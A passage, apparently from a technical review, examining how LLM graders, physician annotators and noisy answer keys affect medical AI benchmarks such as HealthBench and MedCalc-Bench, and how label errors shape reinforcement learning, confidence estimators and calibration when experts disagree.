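Borgohain and Mariathas report that HealthBench's standard grader, GPT-4.1, has a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. The physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the conversation's theme. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that the 0.709 mostly reflects the physicians' disagreement, which limits how high any grader can score.

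That may be right, but the limit could also be well above the level of a physician. HealthBench's physicians split on 22.5% of cases, so two of them agree 77.5% of the time. The best a grader can do is to give the mark that most physicians would give. How often this matches a randomly chosen physician depends on how the disagreement is spread:

- If 45% of cases divide physicians evenly and the rest don't divide them at all, even the best possible grader agrees with a physician only 77.5% of the time.
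- If every case divides them 87 to 13, the best possible grader agrees 87% of the time. One that managed only 77.5% would be going against most physicians on about 13% of cases.

A result "as good as a physician" could be the best possible, or it could still allow many mistakes. Most cases have only two marks, too few to tell which is true.

A useless grader can also reach this level of raw agreement. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would agree with them 77% of the time. Its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44, because macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", and its score for "not met" would be zero.

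### Where physicians agree and the grader doesn't

Cases on which physicians agree are a better test of a grader's competence than disputed cases. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on the records of patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat. Three clinical experts marked 108 answers. They agreed with one another on 84.0% of the criteria and with the LLM grader on 80.1%.

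| What the criteria test | Between experts | Experts and grader |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the decision | 77.6% | 76.3% |
| Use of the evidence | 77.9% | 77.7% |
| Judging the patient's current status | 69.3% | 69.0% |
| Safety and faithfulness to the record | about 97% | about 89% |

The 97% is an estimate from the overall rate, assuming that the marked sample had the same mix of criteria as the whole benchmark. The same assumption gives the right overall figure for the grader. If the estimate is roughly correct, nearly all of the grader's shortfall is on safety and faithfulness, where it disagreed with the experts several times as often as they disagreed with one another. Zhang and colleagues single out patient status as the grader's weak point because agreement was lowest there, but the experts agreed with one another no more often on that criterion than the grader agreed with them.

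Agreement can be almost perfect when the question is clear-cut. In *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), simulated patients pressed models for treatments they didn't need, such as antibiotics for viral sinusitis. Two physicians judged whether the model gave in and agreed with a kappa of 0.936. A panel of three LLM graders agreed with the physicians at kappas of 0.957 and 0.936.

The same panel never applied the label "avoidance", which means that a model dodged the request, although the physicians applied it to 5% and 11% of the conversations. One grader applied it to 7%, but the other two outvoted it every time. A high kappa on one judgment therefore doesn't guarantee a high kappa on another, and *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a grader separately on every criterion.

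### Which physicians, and which comparison?

A grader's result also depends on which experts' marks it is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a grader that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. When experts are divided, as on the ear infection question, almost any mark a grader gives will match at least one expert's.

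In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), four graders judged whether models responded with suitable caution when half of the user's last message was missing. They approved between 66% and 84% of 50 answers. Two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%, so the graders look clearly too lenient compared with the first clinician but only somewhat lenient compared with the second.

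A grader scored against adjudicated labels can look better than it is if its score is compared with the agreement between physicians. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians had an F1 of 0.756 against each other, but 0.858 and 0.898 against the final labels. A grader that scored 0.80 against the final labels would seem better than a physician if compared with 0.756, but worse if compared with 0.858 or 0.898. The second comparison slightly favors the physicians, because their own marks helped determine the final labels.

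*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) measures human performance more fairly. It scores each of three physicians against the other two, and a fourth settles any disagreement between those two. The grader passes if its macro-F1 reaches the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% interval includes their average. The second condition is easier to meet with a smaller sample, because the interval is wider.

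None of this solves the problem of questions where more than one mark is defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that, on such questions, the grader that ranks best under one method of collecting human ratings can rank among the worst under another.

### Similar agreement, different scores

In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) graded HealthBench answers with Google's Gemma 4 31B instead of GPT-4.1. They checked it on the same 29,511 physician-marked cases. Gemma's macro-F1 was 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians, so it meets the usual standard.

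They then compared scores for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. "Hard" and "Consensus" are subsets of HealthBench. Consensus uses only 34 general criteria that apply across many conversations.

| Grader | Answers | Full | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI's run | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | New run | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | Same new run | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

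With Gemma as the grader instead of GPT-4.1, the model scored 6.9 points higher on the full set and 11.6 higher on Hard, but 6.4 lower on Consensus. The answers came from different runs, but better answers would be unlikely to raise two scores and lower the third. The bottom two rows are clearer evidence that the choice of grader affects the score, because both graders marked identical answers and their scores differ by 6 to 16 points.

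Both results can be true because macro-F1 depends little on whether a grader's errors are mostly lenient or mostly strict. Suppose physicians mark 50 of 100 criteria as met, and two graders each disagree with them on 22. The first grader passes 11 criteria that the physicians failed and fails 11 that they passed, so it also passes 50. The second passes 18 that the physicians failed and fails 4 that they passed, so it passes 64. Both graders have a macro-F1 of about 0.78, but the second gives a score 14 points higher.

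The check also covered only the consensus criteria. The full benchmark includes other criteria, each written for a single conversation. Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on these, and nobody had compared Gemma with physicians on them. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Consensus score changed too.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues conclude that no single constant can remove the shift, because it is upward for one kind of criterion and downward for another. The correction formula for accuracy scores would need separate error rates for each kind. They compare models only under the same grader, which is sensible, but the ranking can still depend on which grader is used. In a separate test, they had graders choose the better of two answers. One fine-tuned model, EuroLLM-9B, won 34%, 51% or 71% of its comparisons with the original version, depending on the grader. Larger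 differences between models seem less likely to be reversed by a change of grader. *Health-SCORE* compared three systems on HealthBench and reached the same conclusions with GPT-4.1 and o3 as graders.

A grader's strictness can also vary from one set of cases to another. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, had three leading models mark answers that physicians had already scored. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an average of 74%, the same as the physicians, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 57%. Claude was also the strictest of the three on a second set of cases, but the most lenient on a set from an emergency department.

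Buckley and colleagues trained a smaller model on a panel's marks for 93 answers from two of the diagnostic cases. This raised the model's agreement with physicians from 46% to 61%, compared with 67% between physicians. A grader trained this way learns one panel's standards, including any leniency, so its agreement with that panel is not evidence that the panel was right.

A grader's strictness matters most when the benchmark reports how often answers are dangerous. Bassett and colleagues used a jury of three LLMs to score diagnoses from the South African hospital. The jury's diagnosis scores correlated better with the expert panels' (0.68) than a second human panel's did (0.40, on only 30 cases), but the jury was about one point stricter on a five-point scale. In its raw scores, the jury rated 10% to 18% of each model's answers as a serious safety risk. After the team rescaled the scores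 to match the panels', the figure fell to 2% or less, even with a higher cut-off.

Some graders may also favour models from their own company. Afrasyab found that leaving out the grader from each model's own company changed which model looked safest. Neither Buckley and colleagues nor Bassett and colleagues found such favouritism when they looked for it, so it may depend on the task.

### Errors that annotators miss

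An error detector flags the parts of an answer that are wrong. To test one, researchers need a list of the real errors, but people overlook most of the errors in long answers.

Cecil and Freedman measured this in *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) with a dataset called MDHJudgments. Three chatbots wrote 541 answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. The chatbots were prompted to include a factual error in 140 of the answers. The researchers split the answers at line breaks and studied the 1,741 sections in which all the annotators saw a claim to check.

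The first-pass annotators were medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers. They all agreed on 77% of the sections, and in all but six of those they agreed there was no error. GPT-5 then checked the sections and flagged hundreds that the annotators had passed.

The researchers sent 834 sections to adjudicators. Annotators had disagreed about 402 of them, and only GPT-5 had flagged another 389. Everyone had missed a planted error in 35 more, and in the last eight, annotators had found an error that GPT-5 had missed. Medical experts reviewed every section, and so did fact-checkers, who looked for published evidence. The medical experts found errors in 692 sections (83%), and the fact-checkers found errors in 596 (71%).

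Cecil and Freedman paired each annotator's verdict with each medical adjudicator's verdict on the same section. In 70% of all pairs, the annotator passed a section that the adjudicator marked as wrong. The annotator missed the error in 83% of the pairs where the adjudicator found one. Annotators who were medical professionals missed more than the students and AI researchers, perhaps because only the students and researchers had instructions to consult a source.

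Some of these misses occurred because annotators and adjudicators defined errors differently. For example, the annotators were told not to verify references, while adjudicators could count a false citation as an error. But the adjudicators rated 35% of the sections as having a major error on first reading, so not all the misses were trivial.

The adjudicators may also have been too ready to find errors. Of their first verdicts, 65% were "error". After they read comments from GPT-5 and the annotators, most of which alleged a mistake, the share rose to 85%. In 12% of cases the medical expert had first wanted to do more research, and nearly all of these became "error" verdicts after the expert read the comments. The comments may have revealed real mistakes or persuaded the adjudicators of false ones, and these figures don't separate the two, so 65% is the more cautious estimate.

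### Why 81% agreement gave an alpha of 0.05

Two medical adjudicators reviewed 114 of the same sections. Both found an error in 90, neither found one in 2, and they disagreed on 22, so they agreed on 81%. But 89% of their verdicts were "error", so they would have agreed on about 80% by chance, and alpha was only 0.05.

When one adjudicator found no error in a section, the other agreed only 15% of the time (4 of 26 verdicts), so a single "no error" verdict from this pool is weak evidence that the section is correct. Fact-checkers agreed with each other less often than adjudicators did, on 67% of sections, but their alpha was higher, at about 0.15, because they found no error in more sections.

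The low alpha doesn't prove that medical experts can't recognise errors. Almost every section was in the pool because someone had flagged it, which left few clearly correct sections for two experts to agree on. Alpha could be much higher on a random sample of sections, but Cecil and Freedman didn't collect one.

### One detector, three scores

Two numbers usually describe an error detector. Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that it flags. Cecil and Freedman calculated both for GPT-5's original flags, and for a typical single annotator, against different reference sets:

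| Reference set | GPT-5 precision | GPT-5 recall | Annotator precision | Annotator recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections on which annotators agreed | 2% | 83% | – | – |
| With medical adjudication added | 90% | 71% | 87% | 21% |
| With fact-checking added | 90% | 80% | 75% | 20% |

By the first row, GPT-5 is useless as a detector, because about 98% of its flags are false alarms. By the other two, it is right nine times out of ten. (The 83% recall in the first row means that it found five of six errors.)

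The better scores are also biased, because the second row counts about 920 sections that nobody flagged as correct, although no adjudicator saw them. If 10% of them contain an error, that adds 92 errors to the 692, and GPT-5's recall falls from 71% to 63%. The pool also can't be used to estimate how often chatbots make mistakes, because the researchers chose sections that looked suspicious.

Detectors that didn't help build the pool are at a disadvantage. Against the medical reference, new runs of GPT-5 had a typical precision of 82% and recall of 67%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had 83% and 59%. Some of their apparent false alarms are probably real errors that no adjudicator has reviewed.

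Other datasets probably have the same gaps. Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 on MedExpert, a set of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Medical adjudicators reviewed 65 sections that GPT-5 had flagged and MedExpert's annotators had not, and upheld 51 of the flags (78%). Some of the upheld flags concerned minor points, such as the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, that may be outside MedExpert's intended scope. At least one was for an error about how much bleeding is normal after the procedure, which could have harmed a patient.

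### Choosing the wrong detector

An incomplete list of errors can make a hospital choose the worse detector. Suppose a test has 1,000 sections and 100 real errors, of which the annotators listed 20. Detector A flags 80 sections and detector B flags 20:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that match the annotators' list | 16 | 16 |
| Flags that are real errors | 70 | 18 |
| Measured precision | 20% | 80% |
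| True precision | 88% | 90% |
| Measured recall | 80% | 80% |
| True recall | 70% | 18% |

The two detectors have the same measured recall, but four out of five of A's alerts appear to be false. A hospital that wanted to spare its clinicians unnecessary alerts would pick B, even though B misses 82 of the 100 errors. A's measured precision would fall further with each additional error it found that the annotators had missed.

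To avoid this, evaluators can have adjudicators review each detector's unmatched flags before counting them as false alarms. The adjudicators also need to review a random sample of the sections that nobody flagged, mixed in with the others so that they can't tell which are which, and to give a first verdict before reading any comments. For example, they could review 200 of the 920 unflagged sections in MDHJudgments. If 20 of those contained errors, the best estimate would be that 92 of the 920 do, with a plausible range of about 60 to 140.

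## What do models and estimators learn from bad labels?

Models and estimators learn to reproduce the labels, including any mistakes that follow a pattern. On a benchmark of medical calculations, a model trained on the original labels scored about nine points lower than a copy trained on corrected ones, though some of that gap comes from how the researchers scored the test. A confidence estimator trained on randomly wrong labels still ranks answers correctly, but its confidence is too close to 50%. If the errors are systematic, the estimator learns to predict the answer key's mistakes, and a test set with the same mistakes will overstate its performance.

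Developers use correctness labels to determine which answers to reward when they train a model to answer questions, but they train an estimator to predict the labels themselves.

### A benchmark partly labelled by GPT-4

MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can calculate medical scores from a patient's notes. One score, LACE, estimates the risk of death or readmission soon after leaving hospital. A patient might get 4 points for a four-day stay, 3 for an emergency admission, 2 for other illnesses and 2 for recent emergency visits, for a total of 11. The benchmark has 10,053 training questions and 1,047 test questions, covering 55 such calculations. To produce the labels, GPT-3.5 matched patients to calculations, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts, and scripts did the arithmetic.

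Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check the test labels in two ways. In the first check, they gave the model each label and GPT-4's derivation of it, and had it look for clinically important mistakes. They ran this check five times per question, and the model flagged 279 labels (26.6%) in at least four of the five runs.

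In the second check, the team gave Gemini only the notes and the question. It could search the web, run code or answer "unknown". The team accepted a new label when at least four of five runs agreed, or in some cases when three agreed and another came close. This gave new labels for 887 questions. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, the benchmark's margin for a correct answer, and another 66 were "unknown". These two groups make up 27.3% of the test set.

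The errors came from every stage of the process:

- GPT-4 recorded a haemoglobin level of 17.1 g/dL as albumin, which can't be that high. The notes gave no albumin level, so the question was also underspecified.
- The script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one item twice.
- One question asked for a sodium correction meant for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low.

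Three physicians then recalculated 50 of the disputed scores, one physician per question. The new labels agreed with the physician on 37 questions (74%), while the original labels agreed on 10 (20%).

A fifth to a quarter seems a reasonable estimate of the share of test labels that are wrong or impossible to compute, many times the rate of likely key errors in MedQA. Ye and colleagues conclude that the share is probably at least 27%, which is a little too firm. The two checks gave similar rates, but they used the same model and could share its mistakes. If the original label is right in 20% of all 286 disputes, about 229 labels are wrong, or 22% of the test set. The physicians reviewed cases with especially large disagreements, where the original labels may be unusually bad, but the 160 questions without a new label probably include more errors.

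The benchmark's creators have published revised versions since November 2025. Ye and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.6% on the original version and 80.5% on a revision, which also replaced some of the patient notes.

### Training on the original and corrected labels

Ye and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. Each copy answered every training question eight times, and answers that matched the label earned a reward. Training made answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

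Suppose the right score is 11, and of the model's eight answers, three are 11 and five are 9. If the label is 11, the average reward is 3/8, so the reward for each 11 is 0.625 above average and the reward for each 9 is 0.375 below. If the label is wrongly 9, the reward for each 9 is 0.375 above average and the reward for each 11 is 0.625 below, so training pushes the model towards the mistake. If the label is wrongly 15, none of the answers match, and the model learns nothing about the score from this question.

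Both copies trained on the same 4,593 questions in the same order. One used the original labels and the other used labels from Gemini's second check.

| Test questions | Source of the test labels | Trained on original labels | Trained on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 887 with a new label | Gemini's second check | 62.6% | 71.4% |
| 50 disputed questions | One physician each | 38.4% | 51.9% |

The experiment isolates the effect of replacing one set of labels with another. But in the top row, the same process produced both the new training labels and the test labels. A model could therefore score higher by learning Gemini's tendencies, such as which version of a scoring rule it tends to use.

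It could also gain marks by learning to answer "unknown". The original labels never used that answer, so the first copy was never rewarded for it, but "unknown" is the test label for 66 of the 887 questions. Those questions alone could account for up to 7.4 of the 8.8 points. Recognising missing information is useful, but it is a different skill from calculating a score correctly.

The physician-labelled questions avoid the first problem. Both copies scored 28% on them before training, so the model learned something useful even from the original labels. The final gap of 13.5 points is about seven of the 50 questions. With so few questions, each accuracy has a sampling margin of about 14 points, so the published 95% interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points seems to reflect variation between saved versions of each model. The questions were chosen because their labels were disputed, so the gap should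 be smaller on ordinary questions.

On MedQA and two revised versions of MedCalc-Bench, the copy trained on new labels scored only about one point higher. The new labels were probably better for training, but how much better is uncertain. The experiment didn't test the simpler option of dropping the disputed questions.

### How much noise can a model tolerate?

Two papers from 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write code and randomly reversed some of the test results that determined the models' rewards. With 20% of the rewards reversed, Qwen3-8B scored within one point of its result with clean rewards, although the interval includes losses of up to 2.9 points. Performance dropped substantially at 40%.

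If *p* is the chance that a reward is reversed and *r* is the true reward, the expected reward is p + (1 − 2p)r. When *p* is 20%, a right answer gets an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2, so the model can still learn which is better.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model on mathematics problems labelled with fixed wrong answers taken from its own mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5% when a tenth of the labels were wrong and by 8% to 10% when all of them were. The model earned much higher rewards from the wrong labels than from the right ones because it already tended to give the wrong answers. Training on random numbers as labels reduced accuracy even more and left the model worse than before training, perhaps because it was rewarded only when its answer matched by chance.

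The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model saw a problem, so the errors tended to cancel out. They say their controlled experiments don't cover persistent errors, such as a wrong answer key that penalises the right answer every time. Both papers report small losses at 10% noise.

If the same holds in medicine, an answer-key error rate like MedQA's 2.9% would barely lower a model's overall accuracy. But the model could still have learned the wrong drug for every question on one disease.

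Human errors can also harm training when they are common. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 training examples for translating questions into database queries. Models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate.

Some evidence suggests that medical models can tolerate bad labels. *MedFact-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with imperfect machine-made labels for chest X-ray questions rivalled ordinary fine-tuning on human labels. The comparison changes both the labels and the training method, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the labels alone.

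For free-text answers, an LLM grader often provides the reward. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models on HealthBench with different graders and compared each grader's marks with those of three leading models. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76 on the hard questions. Training with Gemma gave some of the best results, but training with Qwen3 8B made the model worse. A grader's average agreement therefore doesn't show whether training will amplify its mistakes.

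The same three leading models also scored the trained models, so the study would miss any mistakes the three share. Two reviewers checked 50 of one model's marks and found no errors, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

Training with correct labels can still reward bad reasoning. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes this problem in a medical model whose reinforcement learning used only multiple-choice questions. The model was rewarded for choosing the right letter even if its explanation was illogical or factually wrong.

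### What a confidence estimator learns

Suppose a group of answers look the same to an estimator, and a share *q* of them have the label "correct". If the estimator gives them all a confidence of *s*, its average squared error is

q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s².

The derivative is 2(s − q), so the error is smallest when s = q. The logarithmic penalty that developers often use instead is also smallest when s = q. With enough data, the estimator learns how often such answers are labelled correct, whether or not the labels are right.

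Now suppose the true chance of being correct is *c*, and each label has a chance *e* of being flipped. An answer can get the label "correct" because it is right and the label wasn't flipped, or because it is wrong and the label was:

q = c(1 − e) + (1 − c)e = c(1 − 2e) + e.

With 10% of the labels flipped at random, an answer with a 0.90 chance of being correct gets a confidence of 0.82, and one with a 0.10 chance gets 0.18. As long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, answers that are more likely to be correct still get higher scores. With enough training data, random errors therefore harm calibration but not ranking.

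Label errors increase how much data the estimator needs. At a noise rate of e, differences between answers shrink by a factor of 1 − 2e, so for answers near 50%, learning those differences equally well takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% noise and 15 times as many at 37%.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested the effect of label noise on classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. The labels recorded whether Llama 3.1 8B had answered a MedQA question wrongly because it got a medical fact wrong or because its reasoning broke down. Flipping 37% of these labels at random cut accuracy from 66.3% to 60.7%. Guessing gives 50%, so the classifier lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. Liu presumably measured the 60.7% against the original labels, because even the classifier trained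 on those would be expected to score only about 54% against the noisy ones.

This is only indirect evidence about confidence estimators, because the labels were types of failure rather than "correct" and "incorrect". The real disagreements also weren't random. When a stronger model reviewed the labels, it agreed with 88% of those that attributed the failure to a factual error but only 44% of those that attributed it to the reasoning. Liu acknowledges that randomly flipping labels may not capture this pattern.

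### When the errors follow a pattern

Systematic errors in an answer key can train an estimator to assign high confidence to wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and 100 of them concern treatments whose guidelines changed after the key was written. The model gives the current advice on 50 of these and the outdated advice on the other 50. The key is correct for the remaining 900 questions, but the estimator can't tell right answers from wrong ones on them.

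| Answers | Number | Marked correct by the key | Learned confidence | Really correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 900 | 90% | 0.90 | 90% |
| Current advice | 50 | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| Outdated advice | 50 | 100% | 1 | 0% |

On new questions whose key has the same pattern of errors, this estimator would look perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.70. With correct labels, its AUROC would be 0.30, worse than guessing. An estimator that gave every answer the same confidence would have an AUROC of 0.50 with either set of labels, so a developer who relied on the key would choose the harmful estimator.

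Testing an estimator on new questions doesn't reveal that it has learned systematic labelling errors when the test labels contain the same errors. Such a test normally detects memorisation of the training data, but a learned pattern of errors also matches the test labels. Finding the problem requires labels from another source, such as physicians working from current guidelines.

Liu also trained a probe to predict whether Llama's answers matched the MedQA key. Its AUROC was 0.716 on held-out answers to the training questions and 0.610 on the test set. Liu attributes most of the drop to differences in how the two sets of answers were generated. Both figures are based on MedQA's key, so they don't distinguish the probe's success at identifying medically correct answers from its success at predicting the key's mistakes.

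The same problem arises when people supply the labels. In Cecil and Freedman's study, annotators missed most of the errors that adjudicators later found. A detector trained on those annotators' labels would learn to flag the errors people tend to notice, and would appear most accurate when tested on labels from similar annotators.

### Correcting for noise during training

If the flip rate is known, developers can reverse the compression with c = (q − e)/(1 − 2e), which turns 0.82 back into 0.90 when *e* is 10%. The formula assumes the same error rate for every answer. In the outdated-guideline example, no single value of *e* would rank the current advice above the old.

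Similar corrections exist for reinforcement learning. Zhu and Kang found that one of them brought no consistent improvement, even with the true error rates for their mathematics labels. For questions about medical images, *DiN* (2025) argues that methods based on estimated error rates or noise-tolerant losses tend to do poorly when there are many errors and many possible answers.

A loss is the penalty that training tries to minimise, and a noise-robust loss limits the influence of wrong labels. If an estimator gives a correct answer 0.99 and the key calls it wrong, the logarithmic loss is 4.6, while the absolute error is only 0.99. Absolute error also has a useful symmetry. For any confidence, the losses under the labels "correct" and "incorrect" add up to 1. If *L* is the loss with the true label, the expected loss with random flips is

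(1 − e)L + e(1 − L) = (1 − 2e)L + e.

The same scores minimise this and the clean loss, so random flips don't change what the estimator should learn.

However, absolute error doesn't reward calibrated probabilities. If 60% of a group of answers are correct and the estimator gives them all a score of *s*, the average loss is 0.6(1 − *s*) + 0.4*s* = 0.6 − 0.2*s*, which is smallest when *s* is 1. The estimator therefore learns to report certainty when the answers are only probably right. That may be acceptable for a yes-or-no error detector, but not for a system that has to give clinicians a probability. The loss's symmetry also doesn't protect against label errors that follow a pattern.

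### Training on vote shares

When several physicians have marked an answer, developers can train on the share who accepted it instead of the majority's verdict. If three of five accept an answer, the target is 0.6. An estimator trained on these targets with squared error learns to predict the share of similar physicians who would accept such an answer. Ye and colleagues suggest that a distribution may represent the truth better than a single value when clinicians interpret a criterion differently.

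Majority labels overstate how much experts agree, and they overstate it more when the panel is larger. The confidence of an estimator trained on these labels will therefore depend on the size of the panel.

Training an estimator to predict vote shares doesn't require many physicians per answer. One vote on each of 1,000 answers gives the estimator the same target on average as five votes on each of 200. Using 1,000 answers covers more kinds of answer, while collecting five votes per answer shows which individual answers are disputed.

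This method assumes that the panel represents the physicians whose judgment matters, and it won't correct a mistake that most of them share. The value the estimator learns also depends on how the question is worded. If physicians choose a treatment for the child's ear infection and 40% pick amoxicillin, the estimator learns 0.40. If they are asked instead whether amoxicillin is acceptable, nearly all might agree, and the estimator would learn a value near 1.

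### Discarding suspect questions

Developers can also remove questions that seem faulty. For *Med-R³* (2025), a medical model trained partly on MedQA and MedMCQA, the developers used DeepSeek-V3 to exclude questions that lacked a unique answer or were otherwise unsuitable. This avoids penalising a defensible answer, but the model then isn't trained on questions that have two good answers.

Discarding every question on which a model disagrees with the key is riskier. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions with 30 wrong keys, the model matched 900 keys, 18 of them wrong. Dropping the 100 disagreements would remove 12 wrong keys and reduce the share of wrong keys from 3% to 2%. It would also remove the 88 questions that the model answered incorrectly, which are the most useful for training it, and keep all 18 wrong keys that the model matched.

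Ye and colleagues dropped the roughly 11% of sampled training questions on which Gemini's runs didn't agree closely enough. This probably removed some hard questions along with the faulty ones. When the runs agreed that a score couldn't be calculated, the researchers kept the question and changed its label to "unknown" so that the model could learn to recognise missing information.

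## What confidence should a system report when experts are split?

For a disputed treatment, a system should separately report how likely each option is to be acceptable and what share of physicians would choose that option. A single percentage can't express both, and the percentage that scores best for a given answer differs between common tests. Low confidence can also mean either that the model lacks knowledge or that the question has several good answers, and current confidence estimators can't reliably distinguish the two.

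### Four meanings of 60%

Suppose 60% of physicians would observe the child with the ear infection, 40% would prescribe amoxicillin now, and a system recommends observation with "60% confidence". The number could mean any of the following (the recovery figures come from the earlier invented example of 100 children):

| Possible meaning | Right figure for observation | Right figure for amoxicillin | What rewards it |
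|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is medically right | Near 100% | Near 100% | Calibration tests that label every acceptable answer correct |
| Share of physicians who would choose it | 60% | 40% | Comparison with individual physicians' choices |
| Chance of matching the majority of a panel | 65% with three physicians, 73% with nine | 35% with three, 27% with nine | Calibration tests that use majority labels |
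| Chance that the child is well by day three | 70% | 80% | Calibration tests that use patient outcomes |

AUROC depends on the order of the two treatments, which also changes. Observation ranks above amoxicillin when the treatments are ranked by physicians' votes, but below it when they are ranked by recovery.

A model can therefore fail a test because it rated its chance of being right, while the test measured how often experts agreed with it. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, asked three low- to mid-priced models to diagnose 78 skin complaints and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The ratings were too high compared with how often dermatologists agreed with the models' diagnoses. But a dermatologist's first choice matched the leading diagnosis of two colleagues only 29% of the time, so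 a model that was always right and reported full confidence would probably have looked overconfident too. The ratings also barely tracked how difficult the cases were, a fault that expert disagreement doesn't explain as easily.

### Calibration to a majority vote

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that calibration to a majority label makes no sense when people genuinely disagree. On 100 questions like the ear infection, a model that predicts physicians' votes perfectly would give the more popular treatment 60% each time. A large panel's majority picks that treatment every time, so the model's accuracy is 100%, its average confidence is 60%, and its expected calibration error is 0.40. To look calibrated, the model would have to report 100% and misstate how physicians are divided.

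The demonstration used about 1,500 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A predictor that reported the exact vote shares had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an older language model.

The majority vote is still a possible target, since a forecast of a vote can be well or badly calibrated like any other forecast. But the right confidence depends on the size of the panel, even when the medicine and the model stay the same. If 60% of physicians would endorse each answer and one randomly chosen physician labeled each question, a confidence of 60% would be perfectly calibrated. With panels of three it would be off by 5 points, with panels of nine by 13, and with very large panels by 40.

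Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's whole distribution with the annotators'. Their main measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If a model gives observation 90% and amoxicillin 10% when physicians split 60–40, the distance is (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3. They also compare the entropy of the two distributions and check whether the options are in the same order. Neither check is enough alone. For example, a model that gives observation 40% and amoxicillin 60% has the right entropy but the wrong order.

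The choice of measure affects which fixes seem to work. Rescaling RoBERTa's probabilities cut its calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the annotators fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

### When there are only two or three physicians

These comparisons need far more annotators than clinical datasets usually have. If physicians at large split 60–40 on a question, a sample of three can only vote 3–0, 2–1, 1–2 or 0–3, so a model that reports exactly 60–40 will differ from the sample's vote share by 0.23 on average. The average difference is 0.29 with two physicians and 0.04 with 100. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs a reliable estimate of the distribution.

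Small panels also make the distance favor the wrong confidence report. Baan and colleagues call the distance a proper scoring rule, which means that an honest report gets the best average score. That holds if the vote shares are known exactly, but not if they are estimated from a few votes. In the ear infection example, the true share for observation is 60%, but the report with the smallest expected distance is 100% with one physician per question, 50% with two and 67% with three. The expected squared distance is smallest at 60% for any number of physicians. Small panels still add noise to the squared distance, but the average amount is the same for every model, so evaluators with two or three votes per question should use it.

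Adding more physicians won't help if they share a mistake. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) showed six dermatologists, each with over 20 years' experience, 190 difficult skin images that all of their neural networks had misclassified and 80 control images that all the networks had classified correctly. The dermatologists' majority diagnosis agreed with the dataset's label at a kappa of 0.61 on the control images and 0.08 on the difficult ones. The dermatologists still agreed with one another somewhat on the difficult images (0.275, compared with 0.456 on the controls), so on some of them several experts chose the same diagnosis and it differed from the label.

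Mislabeled images may explain part of this. Selecting images that all the models get "wrong" also selects mislabeled ones, as it does with exam questions. Either way, a model that perfectly matched these dermatologists' votes would be well calibrated to expert opinion but badly calibrated to the dataset's labels.

### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of one answer with a percentage. Suppose a hospital has 99 questions with known answers and wants its sets to contain the right answer 90% of the time. It looks up the probability the model gave to the right answer on each question and takes the tenth lowest, say 0.25. For each new question, the system lists every option with a probability of at least 0.25. If the model gives observation 0.60, amoxicillin 0.35 and the other options 0.05 between them, the set is observation and amoxicillin.

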